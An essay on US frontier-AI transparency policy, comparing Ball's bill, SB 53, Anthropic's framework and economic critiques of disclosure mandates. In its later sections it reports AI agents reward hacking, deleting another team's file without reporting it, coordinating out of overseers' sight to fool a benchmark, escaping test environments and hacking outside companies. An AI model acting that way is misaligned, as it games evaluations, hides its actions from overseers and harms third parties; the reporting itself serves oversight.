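They take under-coverage more seriously. If dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, models from many developers below the threshold could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer, but suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They also argue that the biggest developers would still need special rules because their models would pose risks that others didn't. That is a reason to have such a law, but it does little to address the risk from smaller developers.

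They also decline to say what large developers should have to do. They describe options ranging from disclosure to the constant supervision that nuclear plants receive, and agree only that some meaningful transparency requirement seems justified. Ramakrishnan has since moved further from Ball, calling in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for government bodies or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs.

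### "Be It Enacted"

Ball left the White House in 2025. That autumn, shortly after California enacted SB 53, he published his own federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, and explained it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*. The bill contains two separate disclosure duties.

The bill would require companies that have spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 36 months to publish a safety framework. The framework would set out their capability thresholds, tests and safeguards, and the conditions under which they would stop training or deploying a model. To prevent evasion, the bill adds together the spending of companies under common control, and a stake of 25 per cent can count as control.

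The bill would require a model specification from companies that make language models mainly for children, and from developers that average at least 25 million monthly users in the United States and whose products minors might foreseeably use. The specification would have to include any rules that users can't override, the order of priority when instructions conflict, and an annex on protections for minors. A covered company without such a document would have to write one, which deals with Labenz's objection.

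Ball gives two examples to explain the separate triggers. Character.AI makes companion chatbots that are probably popular enough to require a model specification, but he doubts that it spends enough on research to need a safety framework. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily and plans to release nothing until it has built a superintelligence. Ball thinks the public should know how the company handles the risks, but sees no point in a specification for a product that has not been released.

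The choice of trigger makes a large difference for a company like that. A laboratory that spends $400 million a year on research and has no revenue would pass Ball's threshold after two and a half years. It would never pass the $1 billion *annual* threshold in his paper with Ramakrishnan, or qualify as a large developer under SB 53, which requires $500 million in revenue.

In other respects the bill is weaker than Ball's earlier proposals. It has no whistleblower protection, which he had called essential a year before. It defines critical safety incidents broadly, including the first time a model reaches one of the company's danger thresholds, but it creates no separate duty to report them. The company's framework only has to describe what the company will report and when. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, would enforce the publication duties with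 civil penalties and court orders. Without whistleblower protection, though, the FTC might have trouble discovering that a framework was false.

The bill leaves existing common law in place, so people could still sue for harm. For three years, it also bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that put new obligations on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. The ban covers only laws that regulate how developers build, train, test or release models, so states could still restrict how a therapist or a school uses AI. Ball's essay describes the provision as a ban on enacting such laws, but the bill also bars enforcing them, so it would probably suspend SB 53's disclosure duties too.

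### Disclosure in exchange for preemption

Ball presents the two disclosure duties as a modest concession in exchange for three years without new state rules. A developer would have one set of documents to publish instead of perhaps fifty, and people worried about AI risk would get a national law that would remain in force after the ban on state laws ended. History suggests this kind of bargain has some chance. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it with a federal rule. It is most likely to act when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal one.

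Supporters of regulation might still refuse. California already had a disclosure law when Ball published his bill, so they would be getting something similar to what they had. They would lose the chance to pass stronger state laws and, if Congress or the courts read the ban broadly, the California law's whistleblower protection. Today they could also lose Illinois's yearly audit. Three years is a long time in this field, and Ball himself had told Labenz that a month is like a year inside an AI company.

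Many of them also oppose preemption on principle. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, objects even to temporary bans on state laws. Kokotajlo was more flexible in 2024. He and William Saunders said California couldn't wait for Congress, but noted that a later federal law could replace the state's.

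Companies and free-market groups have reasons to refuse as well. The disclosure duties would be permanent, but the protection from state laws would end after three years, so developers could then face both the duties and state laws. A company might also hope to get preemption without accepting disclosure duties. *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) describes how congressional Republicans tried in November 2025 to add a preemption clause to the annual defence bill at the last minute. Libertarians who object to compulsory publication on principle would dislike even light disclosure duties.

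Ball also had doubts about AI preemption, which he called "a conceptually mangled thing" because Congress would be clearing the way for a national policy that nobody had agreed on. By June 2026 he was also more positive about the states. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he welcomed the similar transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois, and said the real patchwork problem was laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy. If state disclosure laws are converging, the case for preempting them is weaker than it was in 2025.

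The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House draft of June 2026, offers a larger version of the same trade. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the act could displace all three state frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considers it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

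### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic published its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* on 7 July 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. The plan would require large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, and to certify that they comply with it. They would also have to publish a system card with each new model. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, but a company would have 30 days to correct them.

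This plan is stricter than Ball's bill because it requires developers to follow the framework and bans them from lying about compliance. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the ban would make such a lie clearly illegal, so existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who reported it. But the plan requires no model specification or incident reports, and its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out ordinary cyberattacks, which Ball's bill includes. It also doesn't ask for preemption, and Anthropic offered the plan to states as well as Congress.

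Anthropic and several competitors already published similar documents voluntarily, and Anthropic openly said that one advantage of a law was that it would stop any of them from quietly giving up the practice later. The rule would therefore have required little extra work from Anthropic and put more pressure on less open rivals. That doesn't make it a bad rule, but Anthropic's support is weak evidence that it would change how Anthropic behaves.

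Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, says that transparency alone is "no longer sufficient" and asks for independent evaluation and government power to block dangerous deployments. Anthropic would now accept preemption only in exchange for a federal law at least that strong, so Ball's 2025 bill would no longer be enough.

### The authors' interests

Ball became OpenAI's Head of Strategic Futures on 6 July 2026, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where he still holds a post. His team will work on legislative proposals and the company's internal governance, according to *Dean Ball*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which tracks officials' ties to industry. Ball says he will keep writing independently. He wrote all three texts before taking the job. His bill would probably impose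 both duties on OpenAI, but by his own account OpenAI was already publishing a model specification and most frontier developers were writing safety frameworks, so the bill would have required little change from the company.

Kokotajlo argued for tighter rules against his own financial interest, since he had kept his OpenAI shares. Ramakrishnan also helps draft the American Law Institute's principles on civil liability for AI, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Ketan Ramakrishnan*.

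| Proposal | Who discloses | What | To whom | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and Kokotajlo, October 2024 | Frontier developers; no threshold | New capabilities, training goals, safety cases | The public; capability notices could go through a federal institute | Whistleblower reports to government; penalties not specified |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan, July 2025 | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on frontier research (illustrative) | Left open; examples include capabilities, tests and model specifications | The public, government or another suitable body | Left open |
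| Ball's bill, autumn 2025: safety framework | Developers with $1 billion in frontier research spending over 36 months | Thresholds, tests, safeguards, stopping conditions | The public, with redactions | FTC |
| Ball's bill, autumn 2025: model specification | Makers of children's models; developers with 25 million monthly US users, if minors may use the product | Intended behaviour, priority of instructions, protections for minors | The public, with redactions | FTC |
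| Anthropic, July 2025 | Largest developers; example thresholds of $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Safety framework, system cards, certificate of compliance | The public, with redactions | Attorney general, after 30 days to correct a violation |

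## The free-market case against a disclosure mandate

Ball expects that a duty to publish will stay cheap and keep officials out of product decisions. Other analysts with similar politics doubt this. They think that reporting duties tend to grow, that states will write them differently and that small companies will struggle with them most. They also suspect that the documents will contain little useful information, and that private testers can supply better information without a law. Few of these critics reject every form of disclosure, and some of their arguments are stronger against a badly drafted mandate than against mandates in general.

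### From reports to control

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, dislikes rules that apply before anyone is harmed. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), his statement to a House Judiciary subcommittee, he contrasts Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. He thinks the European approach treats entrepreneurs as guilty until they prove themselves innocent.

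Thierer came closest to explaining how paperwork turns into control in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2025), his comments to a House working group five months earlier. He was discussing state algorithmic discrimination bills that put "preemptive paperwork mandates" on companies and use open-ended terms such as "reasonable care". Companies then have to wait while officials interpret and reinterpret these terms, which he expects to become a highly politicised permitting process.

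He didn't apply this to frontier disclosure laws, but something similar could happen under SB 53. The attorney general can't reject the danger thresholds that a company sets for itself, but can investigate whether the company is following its framework. A company that wants to avoid an investigation might informally ask the attorney general's office what it would like to see, then add a test or delay a release in response. The state would gain some control over the product without passing another law.

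Supporters of disclosure have given critics some reason to worry that a mandate will expand. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 "a first step" and quotes Governor Newsom's remark that it "does a little, not enough". AI companies opposed the bill as the start of a slippery slope, according to Albergotti's *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (2025). Illinois then required a yearly audit only six months after California's law took effect, too soon to know how well unaudited reports worked.

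Duties can also accumulate within a single bill. In a critique of an early version of New York's RAISE Act, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) asked why a model that had passed an independent audit should also have to meet a separate "reasonableness" standard before its developer could deploy it.

Supporters can reply that legislators have removed duties as well as added them. California replaced SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements with publication requirements, and New York's RAISE Act, as enacted, doesn't require audits. One version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down but, according to the California Assembly analysis, would not have required them to have that ability. Legislators also wrote SB 1047 before any state had a frontier disclosure law, so they evidently don't need such a law as a stepping stone to stricter rules.

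Thierer's preferred alternative is a "learning period", a temporary ban on new AI rules while policymakers work out which problems deserve attention. Ball gives a similar reason for putting off other regulation, but the two differ over where policymakers would get their information. Under Thierer's moratorium, officials would depend on accidents, outside research and whatever companies volunteered. A mandate adds little if those sources are enough, but if they aren't, policymakers could know little more at the end of the moratorium than at the start.

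### Fifty sets of rules

Thierer told the subcommittee that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. By March 2026, legislators in 45 states had introduced 1,561 such bills, according to FREOPP's *AI regulation is coming to your state*. These counts include bills on matters such as discrimination and child safety, so they are a poor guide to how many disclosure regimes a frontier developer will face.

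He makes two complaints about state laws, and they call for different answers. One is that the laws will conflict, so companies will have to work with dozens of definitions of the same terms. The other is that companies will instead follow the strictest large state, so legislators in California or New York will end up making policy for people who never voted for them. He adds that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available in Washington.

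In *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, explains why conflict would be so costly. When California banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in certain conditions, farmers elsewhere could build new pens for the California market. A developer can't do the equivalent, because training a second frontier model for one state might cost a billion dollars and take months.

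That is a strong argument against state laws that change how companies train models. It is much weaker against a duty to publish, since a company can post the same framework for every state. Frazier himself would let states set disclosure duties "in specific contexts", though he would leave regulating the development of frontier models to Congress.

Developers can also comply with all the enacted laws fairly easily. A developer that meets New York's disclosure rules has little more to report in the other two states, apart from the Illinois audit. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks, according to the CSIS study. This similarity weakens the complaint about conflict but strengthens the one about domination, because the Illinois audit will examine companies whose customers mostly live elsewhere.

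Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who shared his worry about a patchwork of state rules. One, New York's Kathy Hochul, had said the week before that such a patchwork was no model for inspiring innovation, but she signed the RAISE Act three months later.

A patchwork of state laws is a reason to have one federal mandate instead of several state ones, and Thierer accepts this. He wants Congress to override state laws on frontier models and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversee the models' safety. He also says Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules, including new transparency requirements, if they pass a strict cost-benefit test. Satya Marar's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) presents a similar choice between 50 competing regimes and a clear federal baseline.

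So Thierer and supporters of disclosure disagree largely about whether to keep the state laws, which he would suspend, in force until Congress acts. Congress had enacted neither a baseline nor a moratorium by December 2026, so suspending the state laws would have left the country without any disclosure mandate for frontier developers.

### Who can afford the lawyers

Preparing a disclosure report costs about the same whatever the size of the company. If staff and legal fees come to $2 million a year, a developer with revenue of $20 billion spends 0.01 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million spends 10 per cent. The large developer may even welcome the rule, because it keeps competitors out.

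Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes this case in *AI Model Facts*. He thinks companies that fear penalties will have to spend a lot on checking their disclosures for errors. A big company already has lawyers and policy staff to do this, and can negotiate with regulators over the details. A start-up may not have a general counsel, so its founders do the work instead of building the product. He expects mandates to concentrate the AI market among fewer companies over time.

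Kristian Stout makes a related argument in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026). He argues that a ban on open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download, would legally protect a few American companies from competition. A disclosure duty is far milder than a ban, but it could have a similar effect if it covered small developers of open models, who may earn little from each release.

SB 53 deals with this through its thresholds. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare start-ups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. At that level, the $2 million in the example is 0.4 per cent of revenue. The computing threshold also excludes most companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded it.

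However, the exemption can also leave out risky models. Carnegie notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard for legislators to protect small developers and still collect information from everyone whose models might be dangerous.

### A label instead of a report

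Perault doesn't want to abolish mandatory disclosure. He would reduce it to a short fact sheet, which he calls AI Model Facts. Whenever a company released a new base model (one trained from scratch, which others may then adapt), it would have to publish:

- the model's release date and the date at which its training data ends;
- the languages it supports;
- the location of the company's headquarters;
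- links to the terms of service and any content or privacy policies;
- possibly, results on well-established benchmarks that are cheap to run.

The developer would correct the sheet if it learned of an important error. Start-ups that only adapt another company's model would not have to describe how that company trained it. Perault compares the scheme to registering a website domain, which requires a few plain facts about the owner. He also thinks courts are more likely to uphold such a label than a duty to speculate about future dangers.

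Some of this overlaps with the basic facts that SB 53 already requires from every frontier developer. Perault's rule would also cover some developers that SB 53 does not, because his article sets no minimum size. A start-up that trained a small base model, for example, would have to publish a fact sheet under his proposal but has no obligations under SB 53.

The label would help a customer who wants to know whether a model works in Portuguese or has information about last month's election. It contains nothing about dangerous capabilities, safeguards, incidents or models in internal use. Someone who lives near a water plant that a hacker might use the model to attack would learn nothing useful from it. The proposal therefore replaces the provisions of the state laws that address inconvenience to buyers and drops those that address catastrophic risk.

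Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so the costs Perault wants to avoid would fall partly on its own portfolio. The firm also opposed New York's law, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. Perault's point about fixed costs is still sound, but it is a better argument for exempting small companies than for giving large ones a shorter form.

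### When careful and careless companies file the same report

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, published in the Wall Street Journal in March 2026, the economist Roland Fryer worries less about the cost of disclosure than about whether it reveals anything. He starts from information asymmetry, meaning that a regulator can't see a company's true costs, motives or daily behaviour, and the company knows this and acts strategically. If every developer must file the same kind of report, a careless developer can copy the reassuring language of a careful one.

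Fryer's remedy comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules for people who know more than the rule-maker. The government would offer companies several regulatory options, designed so that careful and careless companies prefer different ones. One option might be lighter rules for companies that open everything to a certified auditor. Another might be no inspection but strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, even if nobody can prove it was negligent.

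Suppose the audit costs a developer $5 million a year, plus a $200 million penalty if the auditor finds a serious hidden risk. The auditor catches a careless developer 60 per cent of the time and wrongly penalises a careful one 2 per cent of the time. A developer that chooses liability instead must pay for any accident, which would do $2 billion of damage. A careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of an accident each year and a careless one has a 5 per cent chance. For simplicity, a developer that chooses the audit owes nothing for accidents.

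| Developer | Expected yearly cost with audit | Expected yearly cost with liability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $5m + 2% of $200m = $9m | 1% of $2bn = $20m | Audit |
| Careless | $5m + 60% of $200m = $125m | 5% of $2bn = $100m | Liability |

Each company reveals whether it is careful or careless by choosing the option that is cheaper for it. The careless company also expects to pay $100 million a year in damages, so it has a reason to become more careful.

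The menu works only if the auditor reliably catches careless developers and companies can pay for the damage they cause. If the auditor caught careless developers just 40 per cent of the time, the audit would cost them $85 million on average. They would choose it, as careful developers do, so the choice would not distinguish the two groups. If a company would go bankrupt after paying $500 million, liability would cost a careful developer $5 million on average and a careless one $25 million, so both would choose liability. This is a serious problem for catastrophic risk, because the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns.

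The company also has to know how risky it is. A used-car dealer may know which cars have bad gearboxes, but an AI developer may not know what its models will do. Stout reports that OpenAI called it "unprecedented" when its models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face. A careful company could also become less careful after it chooses the audit, so the auditor would have to repeat the checks.

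SB 53 still has a real weakness, because its maximum penalty is $1 million. A careless developer with a 60 per cent chance of being caught could expect to pay at most $600,000 for a false statement, compared with $120 million in the example. Supporters can answer that each company writes its own framework and must then follow it, so the documents aren't all the same. But a careless company can choose vague commitments, or copy good ones and hope nobody checks.

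Fryer's criticism applies less well to incident reports. He counts New York's 72-hour rule as part of an incoherent system, but an incident report describes an event, such as the theft of a model's weights, and a company could hide that event only by breaking the law. His evidence of harm concerns restrictions on how companies use AI. He says companies he works with have abandoned hiring algorithms that did better than human judgment because they feared legal exposure over discriminatory outcomes. It isn't clear that a duty to publish would have the same effect.

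His menu would also be a strange choice for a libertarian, because every company would face either an auditor with full access or strict liability, and both are more burdensome than anything in California's law.

### Information without a mandate

Perault expects companies to compete over openness, as Anthropic did when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy and as search and social media companies did with their reports on government data requests. Many economists would predict some voluntary disclosure, since a company with good news has a reason to share it. Outsiders can also test models themselves.

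A recent example is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026 and runs without being legally required to. It contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, and collects new attacks through public competitions that have paid out over $1 million in prizes.

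One of the benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task or get a good score. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, repeating each variant five times. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

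| Model | Average share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

For a buyer, Gray Swan's results are better than anything the state laws require. SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests, so a reader can't easily compare two system cards, whereas Gray Swan gave every model the same tasks. Its results also show how much models from a single company can differ, which a company-wide safety framework would not reveal.

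The exact figures deserve less trust than the overall pattern. Faisal reports that the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Results also depend heavily on the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models which almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. A score of 0.8 per cent may therefore be a poor guide to what an agent will do when it can't finish a job honestly.

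Private testers can have awkward ties to the companies they test. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, whose models ranked highest for honesty in Gray Swan's testing. That doesn't show the results are biased, and Google's newest models were among the strongest on another Gray Swan test. But a customer would want to know about these ties.

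Other testers have similar problems. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that the non-profit received 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, worries that evaluators will soften their findings because they hope the company will invite them back. This matters most for tests that need a developer's cooperation. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but OpenAI says it invites outside experts to test its models before release.

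The biggest gap is in information about what happens inside the companies. Gray Swan tests models as customers get them, so it can't see how a developer protects its weights, whether it follows its safety framework, or what it is doing with unreleased models. This is the information that market-oriented supporters of a mandate most want, and they doubt that companies will keep volunteering it. A supporter of New York's law argued in Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that developers had already broken voluntary commitments because the race to release products puts more careful companies at a disadvantage.

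The July attack on Hugging Face is an example of what outside tests miss. It began in a test environment inside OpenAI. Roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board about how to fool the benchmark's scoring system. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken out of a supposedly secure internal environment and hacked into companies. Hugging Face revealed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. The public found out because OpenAI's agents had broken into somebody else's computers. If they had stayed on OpenAI's systems, no outside benchmark would have detected them.

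## Missing information or costs borne by others: what kind of problem catastrophic risk is

A hospital choosing between AI models needs information about them. If catastrophic risk is that kind of problem, publishing the facts may be enough, and companies might do that without a law. But someone could also use a model to attack the water plant of a town that was never the developer's customer. If catastrophic risk is more like this, the developer might still take too much risk even if everybody could read every report.

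### Why a company might publish bad news

A well-known theory called unravelling supports Perault's expectation that companies will compete over openness. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six", but may not lie. Buyers reason that a seller with seven apples would have written "at least seven", so "at least six" must mean exactly six, and a box with no label must be empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, however low. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same customer again.

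Grossman's theory is awkward for supporters of a mandate, because in his market the law only has to punish lies. Buyers are suspicious of sellers who stay silent, and that suspicion is enough to make sellers disclose. But a free-market critic who relies on the theory should want much heavier penalties for false statements than SB 53 provides.

The theory also applies outside shops. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, describes a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a regulated company, chooses which facts to show a decision-maker, such as its regulator. If showing the facts costs nothing and the regulator can detect any gap, the regulator assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the company reveals everything. In another version of the game, the company reports the facts that help its case and withholds the rest.

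When disclosure costs something, as it usually does, the worst sellers stay silent. Suppose boxes hold from 0 to 100 apples, with every number equally common. Each apple is worth $1, and an honest label costs $10. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples won't label their boxes, and buyers will pay $10 for an unlabelled box, the average value of those boxes. A seller with 15 apples would keep only $5 after paying for a label, so he does better without one. In their review of this research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) add that if cost is the only reason for silence, forcing everyone to disclose wastes money.

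### How well frontier AI fits the theory

In Grossman's model, sellers make claims that buyers can check. He contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A released model's score on a public benchmark is like the diamond's weight, because an outside tester can repeat the test. A developer's assurance that no intruder could steal its unreleased model weights is more like the doctor's claim. When quality is hard to check, Grossman thinks a seller can instead offer a warranty against a visible failure, as car makers do. But no AI developer could honour a warranty against a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth.

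The cost condition looks easier to meet. Large developers can afford the paperwork, although some disclosures would also help attackers or competitors. Finding the information is a bigger problem. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that when tests are expensive, a duty to publish the results can lead companies to run fewer of them. A drug company, for example, might study side effects less. Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that rules triggered by dangerous capabilities could discourage testing in the same way. SB 53 could too, because developers choose their own tests.

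Frontier AI least satisfies the requirement that the audience know what information is missing. People buying a box of apples can see the box and know that the seller has counted the apples. In early July 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents were swapping messages on an unapproved bulletin board, so nobody could hold the company's silence against it. A mandate can help by listing what a transparency report must contain, so that readers can notice a missing item and become suspicious. But they still won't notice the absence of a test they have never heard of.

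The developer may not know how risky its system is either, as OpenAI's surprise at its agents' escape suggests. Buyers can infer little from a developer's silence if the developer knows no more than they do.

The apple example also assumes that everybody prefers more apples to fewer. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) deals with companies that aren't sure what their audience wants. A finding that a model is excellent at breaking into networks might attract a defence contractor and alarm a senator, so a developer could reasonably decide to keep quiet about it. Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking even though some brands were less harmful than others. The AI developer with the best safeguards against biological weapons may hesitate for the same reason, since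 advertising those safeguards reminds people that the technology could help make such weapons.

So the theory gives critics of a mandate good reason to expect developers to voluntarily disclose facts that are flattering and easy to check, but much less reason to expect them to disclose security failures, incidents or unreleased models. The patchy record of voluntary disclosure before SB 53 roughly fits that expectation. Unravelling is incomplete even in simpler markets. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58 per cent of restaurant inspections in one Arizona county led to a voluntary online grade.

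Of the eight assumptions Dranove and Jin list behind the theory, the most important for catastrophic risk is that customers will pay for any improvement in quality. A hospital will pay for a model that leaks fewer of the hospital's records, but it may not pay extra for one that is harder for a stranger to use in an attack on a water plant. If it won't, a developer with better safeguards gains nothing by saying so, and its competitors can stay silent without losing business.

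### When strangers bear the cost

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a typical market failure. Its example is a system that people use to make intimate images of others without consent. The harm falls on the victims and doesn't appear in the developer's accounts. The report adds that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, argues that developers could make trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the economy, and that if this AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to hold them liable. This argument is not a finding of the survey, but the incentive it describes is real.

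Investors don't solve the problem, even well-informed ones. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, write the value of a risky AI investment as

E(X) − λσ(X)

where E(X) is the average return, σ(X) measures how widely the return might vary, and λ is how much the investor dislikes that variation. Disclosure would give investors better estimates of E(X) and σ(X). But E(X) is a private return. As Tomei and colleagues note, it leaves out harm to outsiders unless somebody adds it to the calculation.

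Lawsuits are the usual way to make a company bear the costs it imposes on others. If a court makes a company pay for all the damage it does, the company has the same reason to avoid accidents as its victims do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains why this fails when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage can lose only $30,000, and so will treat the larger accident like a $30,000 one. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can't lose more than it owns. It may therefore build a plant it shouldn't, and spend too little on safety.

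### A $200 million precaution

Suppose a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion accident, and the developer could halve that chance by spending $200 million. The precaution would prevent an average of $500 million in damage (0.05 per cent of $1 trillion), so society should want it.

Now suppose the developer is worth $50 billion. That is the most it can lose in an accident, so the precaution saves it only 0.05 per cent of $50 billion, or $25 million, and it won't spend $200 million on it. The example assumes that everyone knows the odds, the damage and the price of the precaution, so publishing them wouldn't change the developer's choice unless a reader did something that affected its profits.

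Shavell's worry that a plant may be built when it shouldn't be also applies to releasing a model. If the model would earn $400 million, the developer will release it, since the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. Expected damage is $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so on these numbers society would be better off if nobody released the model.

The developer's choice depends on how much it has to lose and on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the precaution only lowers the chance of paying damages, while under a negligence rule it removes the developer's liability, because a company that has taken proper care owes nothing.

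| What the developer can lose | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence | Does it buy the $200 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million | No |
| $300 billion | $150 million | $300 million | Only under negligence |
| $1 trillion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

A company breaks even on taking the precaution when its wealth is $400 billion under strict liability, or $200 billion under negligence. This is an instance of Shavell's general result that companies have an incentive to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. But a negligence rule works only if a court can find out that the precaution existed and that the company skipped it.

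Frontier developers differ a lot in how much they can lose. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurer, asks which of them could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on Trout's mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay. Most of the start-ups probably couldn't, though Anthropic and OpenAI might be able to raise the money if their investors didn't panic. The accident in the example is 50 times as large as that judgment.

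But Trout worries less about judgment-proofness than about the race for market share and safety research that helps competitors who haven't paid for it. The race could make even the trillion-dollar company in the table skip the precaution. Suppose the precaution delayed the company's release by a month and a rival took $600 million of its profits. It would then cost the company $800 million to save $500 million under strict liability. Most of that $600 million is a transfer from one company to another, so the precaution would still be worthwhile for society.

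Shavell discusses several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and criminal penalties, but not publishing information. He says well-informed victims could buy their own insurance, but this would compensate them for an accident without preventing it. Some of his remedies would trouble free-market analysts. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), he warns that an asset requirement can keep out companies that ought to be in the market. A rule requiring $400 billion in assets to train a frontier model would exclude almost every start-up.

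For the worst accidents, no payment made afterwards would work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that developers put up money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy an unsafe system without independent certification, even if no accident occurs. Even this remedy depends on an outside certifier having detailed information about the system.

### What information can do about an externality

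Supporters of disclosure can accept this arithmetic and still defend a mandate. In the example, the developer skips the precaution because doing so costs it only $25 million on average. If other people's reactions to a published report raised that cost above $200 million, the developer would take the precaution.

Legislators are the most obvious people to react to the reports. The precaution has a net benefit to society of $300 million. If the reports made a legislature 10 percentage points more likely to require it, they would be worth $30 million on average, far more than the roughly $2 million a developer might spend preparing them. But reports can also mislead legislators. If they also raised the chance of a useless rule costing $300 million by 10 points, the gain would disappear.

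Courts can use information to connect damage with whoever caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists harm that is hard to trace as a reason for weak incentives. Such harm is an externality that exists partly because information is missing. A published record of which safeguards a company had in place could allow victims to bring an ordinary lawsuit. That would do little about damage that exceeds the company's assets, but many serious accidents are smaller than that.

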